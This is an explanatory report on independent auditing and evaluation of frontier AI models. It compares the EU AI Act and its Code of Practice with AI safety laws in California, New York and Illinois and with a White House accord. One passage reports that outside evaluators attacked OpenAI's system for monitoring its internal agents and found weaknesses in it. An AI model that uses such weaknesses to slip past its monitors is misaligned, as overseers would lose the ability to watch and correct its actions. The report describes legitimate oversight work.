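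OpenAI's staff may also hesitate to talk. In October the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Whoever is right, the firings give employees a new reason to be careful about telling assessors about problems.

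No reported term at either company lets an assessor stop a training run or postpone a release. Short studies can still lead to repairs. METR and Redwood each sent one person to OpenAI to spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their first study with one lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would see how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model.

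## Which audit proposals became legal duties

Nearly everyone who tested frontier models between 2022 and 2026 needed the developer's consent. Two laws have since limited developers' freedom to refuse. In the European Union, the European Commission can now examine a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. In Illinois, the largest developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York also have laws on frontier models, but lawmakers in both states removed a yearly audit requirement before passing them.

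### The European AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own draft of the AI Act, with a new article on foundation models. The article would have required developers to show that they had identified and reduced the risks their models posed to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. According to the law firm Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), developers could have relied on independent experts to help. A developer that used only its own staff would probably have complied too.

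The final Act of 2024 keeps its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that are among the most capable and could do serious harm across the EU. As adopted, the Act presumed that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations posed this risk. The European Commission lists the developers' main duties as evaluating these models, assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. The Act's preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing, but no article requires developers to use outside testers.

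These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, but kept the Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models.

### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

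The Act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reported that the first draft included independent expert testing before deployment, by outside evaluators and by the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge mentions later discussions about removing the requirement, but the final text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), kept it. Besides testing a model with their own staff, developers who sign must have qualified independent evaluators test it, with two exceptions.

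The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score no higher on up-to-date benchmarks, and there must be no known difference that would add much to the risk. The earlier model can be one that went on the market before the Code appeared, so it may never have been tested by an outsider. Comparison with such an old model probably matters little for frontier models, which normally score higher than anything from mid-2025. But a developer can also compare a new model with one that has since gone through the full assessment, so a series of similar models might need only one outside evaluation.

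The second exception is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is a practical answer to the shortage of evaluators, though a developer could end up with no candidates because it wrote very demanding security conditions into its call. It would still have to justify the exception to the AI Office.

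The developer chooses its evaluators, but they must not depend on it financially, operationally or through their management. This would seem to rule out a firm that gets most of its income from one developer, but not a firm with several clients. Where appropriate, evaluators should be able to see the model's activations, gradients and chains of thought, and to test the version with the fewest safeguards.

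Before the model goes on the market, the developer sends the AI Office a report. It includes the evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows, and explains whether and how their input affected the decision to release. It also contains at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can check whether the model was unable to do a task or refused to do it. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

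The Code also contains something close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024. After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the one with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, whether by legal or technical means, which presumably include suspending an account. In return, evaluators must not deliberately misuse private data or endanger the public, among other conditions. The developer can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. But the developer selects the evaluators, using criteria it publishes, so the promise would not cover an uninvited tester like the artist Reid Southen.

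Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer can show that it complies with the Act in other ways, and one that relied on its own staff's tests could argue that the Act requires nothing more.

### What the Commission can do without the developer's consent

*Article 92* of the Act also allows the European Commission to test models itself, either when a developer has supplied too little information to show whether it complies with the Act, or when officials want to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

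The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the detailed rules. Officials can ask for access to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off its logging where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential, so that the developer doesn't learn the test questions. As written, the rules allow deeper access than any outside evaluator is known to have had.

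The Commission, not the developer, chooses the experts. It can find them through an open call, keep a standing list, use public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel. The developer can only object that an expert does not meet the legal criteria.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. But a strict reading would leave the Commission with few experienced candidates, because METR, Apollo Research and most others with recent experience of frontier models work under agreements with developers.

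The Commission can also keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if a risk of serious damage makes the matter urgent and there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The Commission does not have to evaluate every new model, and Article 92 is mainly for cases in which there are already signs of a problem.

### How California and New York dropped the audit

The first legal duty in the United States was only to report. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the federal government about their training runs, how they protected the weights and how the models had performed in red teaming, which the companies could do themselves. The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

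California's legislature had meanwhile passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year. Committee amendments described by the California State Assembly would have started the audits in 2028, but the final bill moved the start up to 2026.

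The auditor would have had to check every duty in the bill's main section on developers, including the duty not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An auditor could hardly have confirmed compliance with that duty without judging whether the model was safe enough. A state agency would have written rules for the audits. Auditors who broke the law deliberately or recklessly would have risked penalties of up to $10 million for related violations.

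Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller models might be just as dangerous. This objection was about which models to regulate and had little to do with audits.

The audit requirement returned the following summer in SB 53. A state working group had recommended third-party assessments, and committee amendments would have made them annual and compulsory (California State Assembly, 2025), but the version that became law on 29 September 2025 did not require them. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using outside assessors. They must also report how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new model, though a developer that involved none can comply by reporting that.

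An early draft of New York's RAISE Act also included a yearly independent audit, but the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 relies instead on published safety plans and incident reports. The law firm Akerman observed that neither state yet had a clear way to verify that developers were following their own frameworks.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois revived the audit requirement in SB 315. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The table compares the audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* with the one in the bill Newsom vetoed.

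| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 315, Illinois (in law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Mainly developers of models that took over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ calculations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| First audits due | 2026 | 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies |
| Auditor's independence | "Independent audit", under rules from a state agency | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; pay may not depend on the result |
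| Auditor's access | Unredacted material, as necessary | All material reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents |
| What the Attorney General sees | The full report, on request | The report, with permitted redactions |
| What the public sees | A redacted report | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days |

The Illinois auditor also has an easier question to answer. SB 315 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it does not forbid the release of dangerous models. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

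Suppose a company's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make a pathogen, and the auditor finds that the company released two of its five models untested. The auditor must report this, and the company must publish the finding, subject to any permitted redactions. If the company had rewritten its framework in January to require the test only once a year, it would have had to publish the change with a justification, but the auditor would have had no breach to report. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, the audit is a compliance review with little adequacy review.

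Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended. That seems right, but a process can work as intended and still miss a danger it wasn't designed to find.

### Objections to compulsory audits

The revenue threshold in Illinois largely answers the objection that audits cost too much. An audit costing $500,000, which is within the range the US Chamber of Commerce gave the NTIA, would take 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. But a new company with billions from investors and few customers could train a frontier model without needing an audit, because its revenue would fall below the threshold.

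The shortage of auditors is harder to deal with. Illinois allowed about 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits. Auditors need experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists, much as Homewood and colleagues suggested. The ban on financial interests could further reduce the number of eligible auditors, depending on how officials interpret it. It plainly covers shares, but may not cover a joint business venture like the one between Anthropic and Accenture.

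Illinois also protects developers' secrets more than SB 1047 would have. Developers can limit the auditor's note-taking, forbid copies, and make the auditor read documents on their premises. They can remove trade secrets and security details from the published report, though they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. The Attorney General's copy may also have redactions, which makes it harder for the state to tell whether the developer has cut too much. However, a separate clause on public records implies that officials might hold unredacted reports.

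According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must run an anonymous internal process for employees to raise concerns, and staff responsible for assessing or managing serious risks can also use a state hotline.

Developers' liability under the Illinois law is limited. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The higher figure is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so someone harmed by a model could not use it to sue the developer for skipping an audit. Developers may therefore worry more about bad publicity than about the fines.

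### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. The voluntary accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, a board committee and an outside "auditor or evaluator". That phrase could mean a yearly audit of the whole company or a few weeks' work on one narrow question.

The accord is unlikely to qualify as a substitute for the Illinois law. SB 315 lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if officials find that it requires audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own. Congress could still override the Illinois law altogether.

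### Which earlier ideas reached the statute book

None of these laws creates the central fund that Raji and colleagues proposed and Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat. An Illinois developer picks and pays its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system. The Commission's arrangement is closer to the reformed Gujarat system, because the Commission appoints the experts and they work on its behalf.

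Proposals to rotate auditors have also had little effect on the law. The Illinois audit clause sets no limit on how long an auditor can stay with one developer. The Commission must consider an expert's earlier appointments when judging independence, but it can appoint the same person again.

AI auditors also have no oversight board like the one that supervises American accountants. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to write rules for audits and would have penalised bad auditors. The Illinois clause requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and best practices, which are well developed for company accounts but hardly exist for frontier models. California's laws of September 2026 provide for state-approved assessors and a register of auditors, but neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an assessor or auditor.

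Raji and colleagues wanted a single public registry of audit results and a national database of harm. In Illinois, each developer publishes its audit report on its own website and sends a redacted copy to the state. Members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents, but the definition is limited to extreme cases, such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. It would not cover a tenant's rejection by a screening program. From 2029 the state will publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

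None of these American laws gives independent researchers a right to use a model, so the European Code goes furthest on researcher access, though it applies only to developers that sign it. Illinois law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but giving the model to outsiders mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore let outsiders test an unreleased model without publishing the report first.
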